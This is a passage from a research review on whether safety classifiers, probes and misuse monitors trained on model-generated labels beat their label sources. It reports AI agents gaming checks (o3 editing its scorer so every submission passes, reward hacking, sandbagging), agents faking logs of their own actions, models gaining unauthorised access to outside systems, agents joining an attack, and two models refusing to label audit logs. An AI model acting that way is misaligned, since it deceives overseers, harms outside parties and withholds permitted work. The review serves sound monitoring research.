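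GPT-4 supplied almost all of WildGuard's training labels for response harm and refusal, and there is little sign that WildGuard corrects more of GPT-4's errors than it adds. WildGuard scored below GPT-4 on both tasks on WildGuardTest, and on replies to adversarial prompts its response-harm score was 68.4, compared with 73.6 for GPT-4.

### How much could be noise

The human labels are uncertain. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more annotators, was 0.72 for refusal on WildGuardTest but only 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. WildGuard's one-point lead on prompt harm comes to about 20 prompts if half of the set is harmful, so a few doubtful majority votes could remove it. The researchers also used GPT-4 to choose which human labels to re-examine, which could have biased the test in GPT-4's favour.

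The choice of instructions for GPT-4 makes a larger difference. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which describes a later classifier, scored GPT-4 again on the same test set and got much lower results:

| F1 on WildGuardTest | WildGuard | GPT-4, first paper | GPT-4, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 88.9 | 87.9 | 79.7 |
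| Response harm | 75.4 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Refusal | 88.6 | 92.4 | 90.0 |

WildGuard is ten points better than GPT-4 at recognising harmful replies by the later figures, but two points worse by the earlier ones. The instructions given to GPT-4 probably account for most of this difference, though the two papers may also have used different versions of the model. A classifier can therefore seem better than the model that labelled its data because that model was badly prompted in the test. GPT-4 beats WildGuard on refusal in both papers, so that result is the most reliable of the three.

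### Two nearly fair comparisons

*HarmBench* (2024) also compares its classifier with GPT-4, the model that labelled its training data, but not with the instructions GPT-4 followed when labelling. The classifier matched human labels on 93.2% of about 600 replies, while GPT-4 matched them on 88.4% using instructions from a different paper. For the training labels, *HarmBench* wrote its own instructions and tuned them until GPT-4 agreed closely with people on these same 600 replies. The comparison leaves out GPT-4 with the tuned instructions, which may have matched human labels as often as the classifier did.

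The training method gives another reason to doubt that the student corrected many of GPT-4's mistakes. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-4 labelled 10,000 to 15,000 new replies, and the team added the ones the student had labelled differently to the training data and retrained the student from the beginning. The student's agreement with GPT-4 and its accuracy on human labels rose together throughout. If the student's advantage had come from departing from GPT-4's labels, closer agreement should at some point have made it less accurate.

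The team also trained a second classifier from a different base model, on half of the same data. It made 26 of the main classifier's 41 mistakes, when about four would be expected if their errors were independent. Both classifiers could have inherited these shared mistakes from GPT-4. Some replies may also be hard for any classifier, or have the wrong human label.

The main classifier's scores in later tests differ by more than its lead over GPT-4. Gao's test on nearly the same replies gave 90.1%, while *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports 82.5% on HarmBench's human labels. The classifier also does reasonably well on other data, where *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found 88.3% accuracy on a separate human-labelled set.

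StrongREJECT comes in two versions. One is a judge that uses a written rubric to score, from 0 to 1, how much a reply would help someone with a forbidden request. The other is a small student model, based on Google's Gemma 2B and trained on the judge's scores for about 15,000 replies. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested both on 1,361 replies that five people had rated, using the median rating as the correct score. They kept the prompts behind those replies out of the student's training data.

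| | Student | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all replies | 0.084 | 0.077 |
| Average error, replies that people scored above zero | 0.244 | 0.196 |
| Rank correlation with people when comparing attack methods | 0.900 | 0.846 |

The student was about as accurate as the judge overall, but clearly worse on replies that people thought gave at least some help. It ranked the attack methods in an order closer to the human one, but with only 17 methods, a few changes in rank could explain that. The comparison is also inexact, because GPT-4 Turbo produced the training scores and the judge in the test ran on GPT-4o-mini. Still, the 2-billion-parameter student came close to a much larger judge without overtaking it, as one would expect from a fairly faithful copy.

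### Newer classifiers

More recent papers report better classifiers but usually don't compare them with the models that labelled the data. The Qwen Team scored its voting models and Qwen3Guard on different sets of examples, so the results don't show which is more accurate. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the largest version a headline average of 90.0 on seven English prompt sets, but that average uses whichever mode did better on each set. Either mode on its own averages about 86, close to WildGuard's 85.8.

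The Qwen Team tried to correct its labels by splitting the training data in half, training models on each half and using them to relabel the other half, so that no model relabelled the examples it was trained on. The team reports that this reduced annotation errors but doesn't give the number of errors before and after. The method cannot remove a mistake made consistently in both halves.

CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter classifier that reads a written policy along with each post. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) labelled the classifier's training data with SafetyKit, a commercial tool that runs on GPT-4. SafetyKit labelled each post under two wordings of the same policy. People reviewed only the posts whose two labels differed, so a mistake that SafetyKit made under both wordings would have stayed in the data.

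The researchers compared CoPE with GPT-4o instead of SafetyKit. On hate speech, CoPE scored an F1 of 91 to GPT-4o's 87 on their own test set, but both scored 84 on Ethos, an outside benchmark. The same process produced the policies in their test set and the training policies, so CoPE may lead there partly because it learned how that process defines violations.

GuardReasoner beat GPT-4o by 5.7 points on average across 13 test sets. GPT-4o wrote explanations for the existing labels in GuardReasoner's training data but did not supply the labels. *GuardReasoner* describes those labels as human annotations, but 68% of the training items come from WildGuard's training set, where most labels came from GPT-4 and the generation process.

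OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that specialised models sometimes outperform a larger general one. On a test that required applying several policies correctly at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% to gpt-5-thinking's 43.2%. It also led by 82.9 to 79.8 on a public moderation set, but was slightly behind on ToxicChat, at 79.3 to 81.0. Before its safety training, the same model scored 32.5% on the multi-policy test, so the training helped. But the report doesn't give the source of the training labels, so these results cannot show whether the model beat that source.

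Two other recent papers also don't settle this question, for different reasons. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares a classifier trained only on synthetic data with other safety classifiers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 classifiers, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, but votes among three language models decided most of the correct answers, so the classifiers' scores mainly measure agreement with those models.

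### When the general model is better

A general model with a short prompt can do better than classifiers built for the job. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests from early 2025 in which recent general models were asked only to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. They scored higher overall than the specialised products on a test set of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones.

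Some of the specialised products had learned to recognise jailbreak templates instead of harmful content. They flagged anything written in a familiar template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and missed dangerous questions asked directly. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard also caught none of the requests encoded in base64, a simple way of rewriting text as other characters, although it did well on more elaborate attacks.

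The comparison disadvantages products with a narrower purpose, such as Prompt Guard, which is designed to detect attacks rather than harmful topics. The researchers tested only five specialised systems, and vendors may set their products to flag little so that they don't annoy customers. The study also did not include the models that labelled the products' training data. But it does show that a specialised classifier can learn a shortcut that a general model avoids when given a one-sentence prompt.

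*CG-Probes (2026)* found a similar gap with newer models and doctors' labels. It compared a small classifier, trained largely on synthetic examples, with a prompted GPT-5.4 on cancer patients' questions to a chatbot. Agreement with the doctors was measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the three scales the doctors used, GPT-5.4 scored 0.73, 0.98 and 0.84, and the small classifier scored 0.65, 0.81 and 0.58. The doctors scored 0.78, 0.96 and 0.82 against one another, so GPT-5.4 was close to the human level on all three. GPT-5.4 had also helped to select the test questions, which may have favoured it. As AI judges approach the level of the people checking them, a classifier trained on their labels has fewer mistakes to correct, and any corrections become harder to detect with human labels.

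### Bias from keywords and dialect

A classifier can also learn a bias from the way people collected its examples, even if every label is right. Hate speech is rare, so researchers often search for it by keyword or topic. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that this made words such as "football" and "commentator" some of the strongest signs of abuse in a widely used collection of tweets, because many of its sexist tweets were about women in sports broadcasting. A classifier that treats "football" as a sign of abuse can score well on more tweets from that collection but fail on ordinary tweets about football.

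Synthetic data can bring the problem back. The Qwen Team told its models to include words such as "bomb", "TNT" and "C4" when generating prompts about explosives. A student could learn the word list unless the training data also has plenty of harmless sentences with those words, such as questions about mining or history. The team's pairs of similar safe and unsafe prompts work against this.

Human labels can be biased too. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that annotators of several popular datasets had rated tweets with features of African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on those datasets learned this pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it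 was probably in.

Such a bias can persist or grow even as a student's average error falls. Suppose a label source labels 10,000 posts. Of these, 500 are harmless posts in a dialect that uses a certain word affectionately, and the source wrongly treats the word as an insult in 300 of them. Its mistakes on the other 9,500 posts are scattered.

| | Source's mistakes | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
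| 500 harmless dialect posts | 300 (60%) | 500 (100%) |
| 9,500 other posts | 1,140 (12%) | 285 (3%) |
| All 10,000 posts | 1,440 (14.4%) | 785 (7.9%) |

The student averages out most of the scattered mistakes but flags every dialect post, because most of those posts were labelled wrongly. Overall it makes little more than half as many mistakes as its source, but it is worse for everyone who writes in that dialect. A human-labelled test would reveal the problem only if it contained enough of these posts and the annotators understood the word.

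Functional tests look for such failures one at a time. For *HateCheck* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,728 short posts to test 29 abilities. Some posts quote hate speech in order to condemn it, some use a slur that a group has reclaimed for itself, and others direct the same hateful sentence at different groups. Each post tests one ability, so a low score points to a particular mistake, such as flagging a slur whatever the sentence means. They found that classifiers with good scores on ordinary test sets often flagged posts that condemned hate, and detected hate against some groups better than hate against others.

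A newer test set, SGHateCheck, adapts the idea to the languages of Singapore. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used it in *LionGuard 2* to test a small classifier that Singapore's government runs. To label the training data, they chose the three of six language models that agreed best with six human annotators. They did not score those three models alongside the classifier, so these results, too, lack a comparison with the label source.

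LionGuard 2 had an F1 between 92 and 99 in Malay, Chinese and Singlish, the local form of English, but only 64.5 in Tamil. It averaged 88 over the four languages, compared with 79 for Meta's Llama Guard 3, but Llama Guard 3 did better in Tamil, with 72.1. LionGuard 2's low Tamil score came from having almost no Tamil in its training data, not from errors copied from the labels. The researchers tried adding local comments that a language model had translated into Tamil, but this made the results worse. They suspect that the translations often lost what had made the comments toxic. If such translations kept their original labels, they would have trained the classifier to treat harmless Tamil sentences as harmful.

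## Do monitors for misuse and misbehaving AI systems learn more than their labels?

A person can usually check a content classifier's answer by reading the same text. This often isn't enough to check a monitor, which may have to judge what a user plans to do with a reply, or whether an AI agent failed at a task on purpose. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code.)

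### Why the truth is harder to establish

The same message can be misuse or legitimate work, depending on who sent it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search those chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But a red-teaming job doesn't prove good intentions. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got one at a contractor.

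Serious incidents are also rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. To look for more, Anthropic filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier AI-run search had missed the fourth, which Anthropic found only after noticing overlooked transcripts while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

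Milder misbehaviour is more common. Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Severe cases of agents evading monitoring and severe cases of agents overstating their success each occurred in about 2% of sessions.

Agents' logs can be too long for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators spent about $400,000 on AI models, largely to help analyse the logs. Some agents had also worked out how to fake records of their own actions, so logs are not always reliable.

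Careful human readers may not reliably identify sabotage either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had an AUROC of only 0.59, meaning they rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Three ways to label misbehaviour

A developer can have a judge read the logs, as with harmful content. The judge can consider an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but the agent's account may mislead it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes a warning from METR's investigators that one of their AI reviewers would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading.

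Another option is to build a labelling rule into the test environment, such as one that labels a coding agent's log "cheating" if the agent edited the files that test its code. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studies coding agents that reward hack, or cheat to get a better score, by using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. If a task has no honest solution, a passing score is strong evidence of cheating, and nobody has to interpret the agent's explanation.

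Researchers can also instruct a model to misbehave and use the instruction as the label. This gives them as many examples as they want of otherwise rare behaviour. But the label is wrong if the model ignores the instruction or misbehaves without one.

These constructed cases show how the last two methods can fail:

| What the agent did | Correct label | Label from the edited-files rule | Label from the instruction |
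|---|---|---|---|
| Received an instruction to cheat and edited the tests | Cheating | Cheating | Cheating |
| Received an instruction to cheat but solved the task honestly | Honest | Honest | Cheating |
| Received no such instruction but altered the scoring program | Cheating | Honest | Honest |
| Deleted an outdated test because the user asked it to | Honest | Cheating | Honest |

A judge could label all four cases correctly if it understood the logs. The third case resembles a real one that Hall and Thompson describe. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system for solving a programming problem, but instead edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. A student trained on the edited-files rule might still catch this if the agent's reasoning resembled the reasoning in logs where agents had edited tests. The student would be less likely to learn that some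 edits are legitimate, because the rule labels every edit as cheating.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

In October 2026 Anthropic described a monitor called self-assessment. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a hidden instruction to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, followed by a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

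Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with the flags of "a stronger prompted classifier". Claude caught 78% of all the conversations that this classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of those with a high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, and the false-positive rate presumably uses the same reference labels, so correcting one of that classifier's mistakes counts as an error. The figures still suggest that most disagreements are about less urgent cases.

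Claude's training labels also came from a stronger model. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Claude Mythos Preview read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. A second stage of training rewarded Claude for accurate flags and categories, and for priority scores close to those of Mythos Preview. The "stronger prompted classifier" may well be the same model or a closely related one, in which case the 78% measures Claude's agreement with the source of its own training labels.

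Anthropic also tried removing all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Catch rates for the missing kind of harm barely fell, and for fraud they stayed above 80%. This is a form of coverage expansion, although Claude had probably already learned a great deal about fraud. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96% at the same false-positive rate, which suggests that much of the ability comes from the model rather than the labels.

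Removing labels is also a much easier test than making them wrong. 凤凰网 says one of the method's weaknesses is that Claude may miss whatever its teacher misses.

The misuse that self-assessment has uncovered is better evidence that it is useful. Zhang, Xia and colleagues write that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 describes two discoveries. In one, a single customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the other, in September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate scams.

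The safety team saw more than a single flag, because every night the system groups flags by organisation and sends the team any account with several serious ones in a day. The report to the national centre shows that Anthropic found the evidence convincing, but a finding by an outside investigator would be stronger confirmation.

These discoveries show that self-assessment can find misuse that Anthropic's other tools miss, but not that it has learned more than its teacher. The teacher might have flagged the same conversations if Anthropic had run it on all of them. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run Claude, while some separate safety models add almost a quarter. A copy that needs so little computing can find new misuse simply because a company can run it on every conversation.

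Grouping the flags by account also makes false alarms easier to manage. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, self-assessment would raise about 13 flags that the classifier rejects for each one it confirms. Random false alarms are spread over many customers, while a criminal operation produces many flags in one account. Systematic false alarms also collect in one account, for example at a company that regularly studies cyberattacks, but Anthropic can address these by listing the authorised work in the hidden instruction.

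Self-assessment worked much less well when Anthropic tested it for blocking attacks immediately. Attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which message had triggered the block and try something else. Self-assessment may also fail to catch a deceptive model, which could lie in its assessment as well as in its reply.

### Probes that read a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates the probability of harm as

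$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each one a learned weight, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed its activations, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

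The student model that classified film reviews was also a linear classifier using a pretrained model's representations, so a probe might correct some label errors for the same reason.

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training conversations were synthetic, and another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each one with a probability of harm. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get dangerous information, excluding red-teamers whose attempts were in the training data. Language models graded the replies against a rubric for each question.

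The probe's test therefore used new attacks and a different method of labelling. When the probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it may have been reacting partly to the subject.

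This is good evidence that the probe generalised, but it doesn't show that the probe corrected mistakes in its labels, because the comparison did not include the classifier that labelled its training data. The probe also performed about as well when trained on the synthetic data's original yes-or-no labels. Either the two sets of labels contained similar mistakes, or the differences between them had little effect on the probe.

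The two separate classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. All three had learned from similar data, so what a student learns depends on the information it can use as well as on its labels. Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a full system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a probe that screens every conversation and a classifier that helps to assess the suspicious ones. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Measuring agreement with a label source can't replace this kind of test, in which people try to find the system's mistakes. But language models graded whether the answers were substantial,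 so the recorded failures would not include any answer they underrated.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote and filtered the training examples. The six test sets included new kinds of text, such as medical notes and real people's messages, but GPT-4o labelled those too, so the study didn't test the probes on a new kind of label.

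At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Both figures are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers removed cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous or was unsure about. They checked some of the labels by hand and usually agreed with GPT-4o. That supports the labels on clear cases, but it is little evidence about the borderline cases they removed.

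Adding as few as 32 examples from the test domains improved the probe's performance. GPT-4o had also labelled these examples, so the probe could have been learning about the new kinds of text, GPT-4o's way of judging them, or both. Human labels for the same cases would have distinguished between these explanations.

Researchers often train deception probes on examples labelled by what the model was told to do. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes partly on examples in which a model had been told either to be honest or to deceive. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they tested these probes on two quite different behaviours: concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability). The type of probe mattered much more for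 telling deceptive replies from unrelated conversations than for telling them from honest replies.

The second comparison is more informative. Ordinary conversations differ from an insider-trading scenario in many ways, so a probe could separate them by reacting to talk of shares and managers. If an honest trader and a dishonest one face the same situation, the probe can't tell them apart by subject alone.

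Automatic labels for the activations themselves have been less reliable. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features had automatically generated labels related to deception, but these features rarely became active when models lied strategically. In an insider-trading test, patterns across unlabelled features did separate deceptive replies from compliant ones. The activations therefore seem to have contained useful information that the labels did not reflect, although the researchers call their findings preliminary.

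### AI auditors and human-labelled logs

Hall and Thompson tested whether five AI judges, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the same cases of misbehaviour in agents' logs as human reviewers. The logs came from METR's MALT dataset and show advanced models working on software and research tasks. METR's reviewers had labelled some of them for misbehaviour in 2025.

The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, gives the catch rates as about 98% for reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is what a 5% false-alarm rate would produce if about 3% of logs contained misbehaviour.

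If a developer trained a monitor on those flags, 60% of its "misbehaviour" labels would be wrong. The monitor could average out random false alarms, but probably not a consistent mistake, such as treating the repair of a broken test as cheating.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are unsuitable when almost every case must be caught, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. They also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs with METR's original prompt. A developer who wanted to label data with these models would have to change the prompt, then measure the error rate again.

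The human labels make this a stronger test than scoring one AI model against another, although the reviewers may have overlooked some subtle misbehaviour.

### Misbehaviour or traces of the instruction?

The sandbagging result needs more caution than the reward-hacking one because of how the cases were made. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task, then edited the instruction out of its recorded reasoning. The model might still have mentioned a goal that nothing else in the log explained, or acted the saboteur more openly than a model with its own reasons to hide an ability would. A monitor trained on such logs could learn to recognise these traces of the instruction, and it would score well on test logs made the same way.

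Even very simple data can carry traces of the instructions used to generate it. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied so heavily on particular words that a classifier could have recognised many of the low-stakes ones from words such as "minor" and "trivial", without learning anything about consequences. The researchers changed how they generated the messages and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily. These steps address obvious vocabulary but may leave subtler patterns.

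A probe may be more exposed to this problem than a monitor that reads the finished log. If the instruction to deceive is still in the model's input when researchers record its activations, the probe can learn to detect the instruction itself. Researchers can reduce this risk by deleting the instruction and rerunning the model on the remaining text to get new activations, but that text would still include the words the model wrote while following the instruction.

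To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need logs in which a model is told to cheat but solves the task honestly, or cheats without being told to. A monitor that has learned to spot the instruction will flag the honest solution, while one that has learned to spot cheating should pass it. The monitor that spots the instruction would probably miss the cheating that nobody asked for.

The insider-trading test provides some evidence of the second kind. In the scenario's original design, a model acting as a trader receives an illegal tip and is under pressure to make money, but nobody tells it to lie about its reasons. If a probe trained on instructed deception can separate lies from honest answers there, it has learned something more general than the wording of its training instructions. But the scenario was written to make lying tempting, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would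 detect a lie that arose in ordinary work.

The results from the AI auditors are harder to interpret in this way. They caught more of the reward hacking than of the sandbagging, so instructing models to sandbag didn't make it easy to detect. But the two behaviours also differ in that cheating often leaves visible changes to code, while deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake. The auditors were also general models with a prompt, so they had not learned from MALT's labels. Their catch rate of around 80% is an estimate for sandbagging that researchers asked for, and a model that sandbagged without being asked might leave much less evidence in the log.

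## How does an evaluation become circular, even with human labels?

A test is circular when its reference labels depend on the source that labelled the classifier's training data. This is obvious when one model supplies both sets of labels, but easier to miss when a paper describes its test labels as human. The model may still have suggested those labels, labelled the easy cases, helped choose the test items or determined which labels people checked twice. The classifier can then score points for mistakes it shares with the model.

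### When the judge supplies the answers

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adapts existing safety classifiers to a new policy without retraining them. Two probes read the classifier's internal state, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts, and estimate the probability that each verdict is right. If the estimate is below one half, the system reverses the verdict. The probes learn from labels by GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model that applied the written policy to each exchange. Sandoval and Topcu also use GPT-5-Nano's labels as the correct answers in their main results. They acknowledge that a gain on this measure is a gain in agreement with GPT-5-Nano, and not directly with the policy.

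To support the judge, they compared its labels with what they call the human labels of two public datasets. The judge agreed with those labels on 91.9% of 16,422 items from PKU-SafeRLHF (a kappa of 0.838) and on 93.0% of 11,708 items from WildGuardMix, which combines WildGuard's training and test data (a kappa of 0.766). They also scored the classifiers again on the datasets' own labels. These are the rates of agreement before and after correction:

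| Dataset | Classifier | On the judge's labels | On the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
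| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

The correction helped all six times when measured against the judge's labels, but against the datasets' labels it helped four times and hurt twice. With the datasets' labels, the average gain fell from about 7 points to 5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and from about 2 points to almost nothing on WildGuardMix.

The last column also contains what looks like label correction. On WildGuardMix, all three corrected classifiers agreed with the dataset's labels more often than the judge, GPT-5-Nano, did. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were already above the judge's 93.0% before the correction, which lowered their agreement towards that figure. Only Beaver started below the judge, and it finished slightly above it.

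But only 1,709 of the 11,708 WildGuardMix items come from the human-labelled test set. The rest come from WildGuard's training set, where GPT-4 labelled nearly all the replies. Beaver's small lead over GPT-5-Nano could therefore mean only that Beaver's verdicts were closer to GPT-4's. WildGuard's fall from 98.7% is also weak evidence of harm, because it had trained on many of these items and had probably learned their labels, right or wrong. Separate scores for the 1,709 human-labelled items would be much more informative.

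*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar problem in a benchmark for code quality. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to score the other 39 directories. The 0.3 comes from the directories used for tuning, so the model's error on the rest is probably larger. Wahi admits that this treats a language model's scores as ground truth, which the paper argues against, and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

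Wahi also describes a program that rewrote an AI judge's instructions and kept whichever version brought its ratings closest to the reference scores. The program replaced the whole scoring guide with placeholder text, so the judge stopped giving ratings in the expected format. The test software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. In another case, a single wrong reference label led such a program to delete correct rules from a compliance checker. A developer who trains many students and keeps the one that best matches the judge's labels is doing the same search more slowly.

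### Labels that a model suggested

The human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF also depend partly on GPT-4. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 gave the annotators a recommended label and a written analysis for each exchange, which they combined with their own reading. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of the finished labels. If fewer than 80% of those passed, the whole batch went back for relabelling. People made two further checks on smaller samples, but only of batches that GPT-4 had accepted.

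An annotator who often disagreed with GPT-4 would therefore have had to redo the work. GPT-4 agreed with ordinary annotators 82.3% of the time, barely above the threshold. If a label passed whenever GPT-4 agreed with it, and GPT-4 checked 100 labels per batch, a typical annotator would have had to redo nearly a quarter of their batches by chance alone.

Ji and colleagues had good reasons for using GPT-4. In earlier work, they had found that people labelled inconsistently even after extensive training, and human inspectors had become a bottleneck. GPT-4 also agreed with the researchers more often than ordinary annotators did (86.2% versus 83.8%), so its influence may well have made the labels more accurate. But that influence also makes the labels a worse test of a classifier that learned from GPT-4, because the annotators may have accepted some of GPT-4's mistakes.

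Some models' scores on these labels are suspiciously high. The groups of people in the project agreed with one another between 83.8% and 88.2% of the time, but GPT-5-Nano matches the finished labels on 91.9% of items, and a classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the dataset reached 93%. One would expect this if GPT-4 had made the labels more uniform and that uniformity was easy for other models to reproduce. The comparison is only a hint, however, because the human figures may cover more detailed labels than "safe" and "unsafe".

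### Labels that people never saw

GuardZoo is a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine older datasets, including WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, call it "human-annotated". They discarded the old labels and had three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, label every conversation as safe or unsafe and name any kinds of harm. If all three gave exactly the same answer, that became the correct label. This settled 20,133 conversations (62%), so human annotators saw only the other 12,327.

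This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, because unanimous labels are more likely to be right than disputed ones. But any mistake that all three models make goes into the benchmark without a person seeing it. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of the conversations. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 32 conversations. If they shared errors as often as the models in Hossain and colleagues' study, all three would be wrong on about 250.

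That would be less than 1% of the benchmark, so it would hardly change a comparison between a good classifier and a bad one. But it could matter for Mo and colleagues' comparison. Their system, RouteGuard, sends each conversation to one or more specialised classifiers. Its best version beats the best single fine-tuned classifier by 0.04 percentage points in accuracy and by less than half a point in average F1 across the kinds of harm. A few dozen wrong labels in the test portion could produce or hide differences of that size.

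RouteGuard and the fine-tuned classifiers were also trained on GuardZoo's labels. They classified 86% to 89% of conversations correctly on the main test, while classifiers without this training reached at most 77%. Much of the gap surely comes from learning GuardZoo's definitions, but some may come from learning the three models' labelling tendencies. Mo and colleagues also tested the classifiers on conversations from ToxicChat and one other dataset, which they had held back entirely from training. The text was new, but its labels came from the same process. RouteGuard's larger lead there is good evidence that it handles unfamiliar text better, but much weaker evidence that it avoids the labellers' mistakes.

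ToxicChat itself uses automation more cautiously. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, collected real messages to a chatbot and scored them with Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic text. They counted every message with a score below about 0.04 as non-toxic, which saved them from reading 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages. In a trial with human labels, this rule missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages. (With so few toxic messages, the true share could be as high as 11%.)

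Perspective detected toxicity very poorly on this data, catching 2.7% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7. It could still identify messages that were almost certainly harmless, because a much lower threshold sent everything even slightly suspicious to a person.

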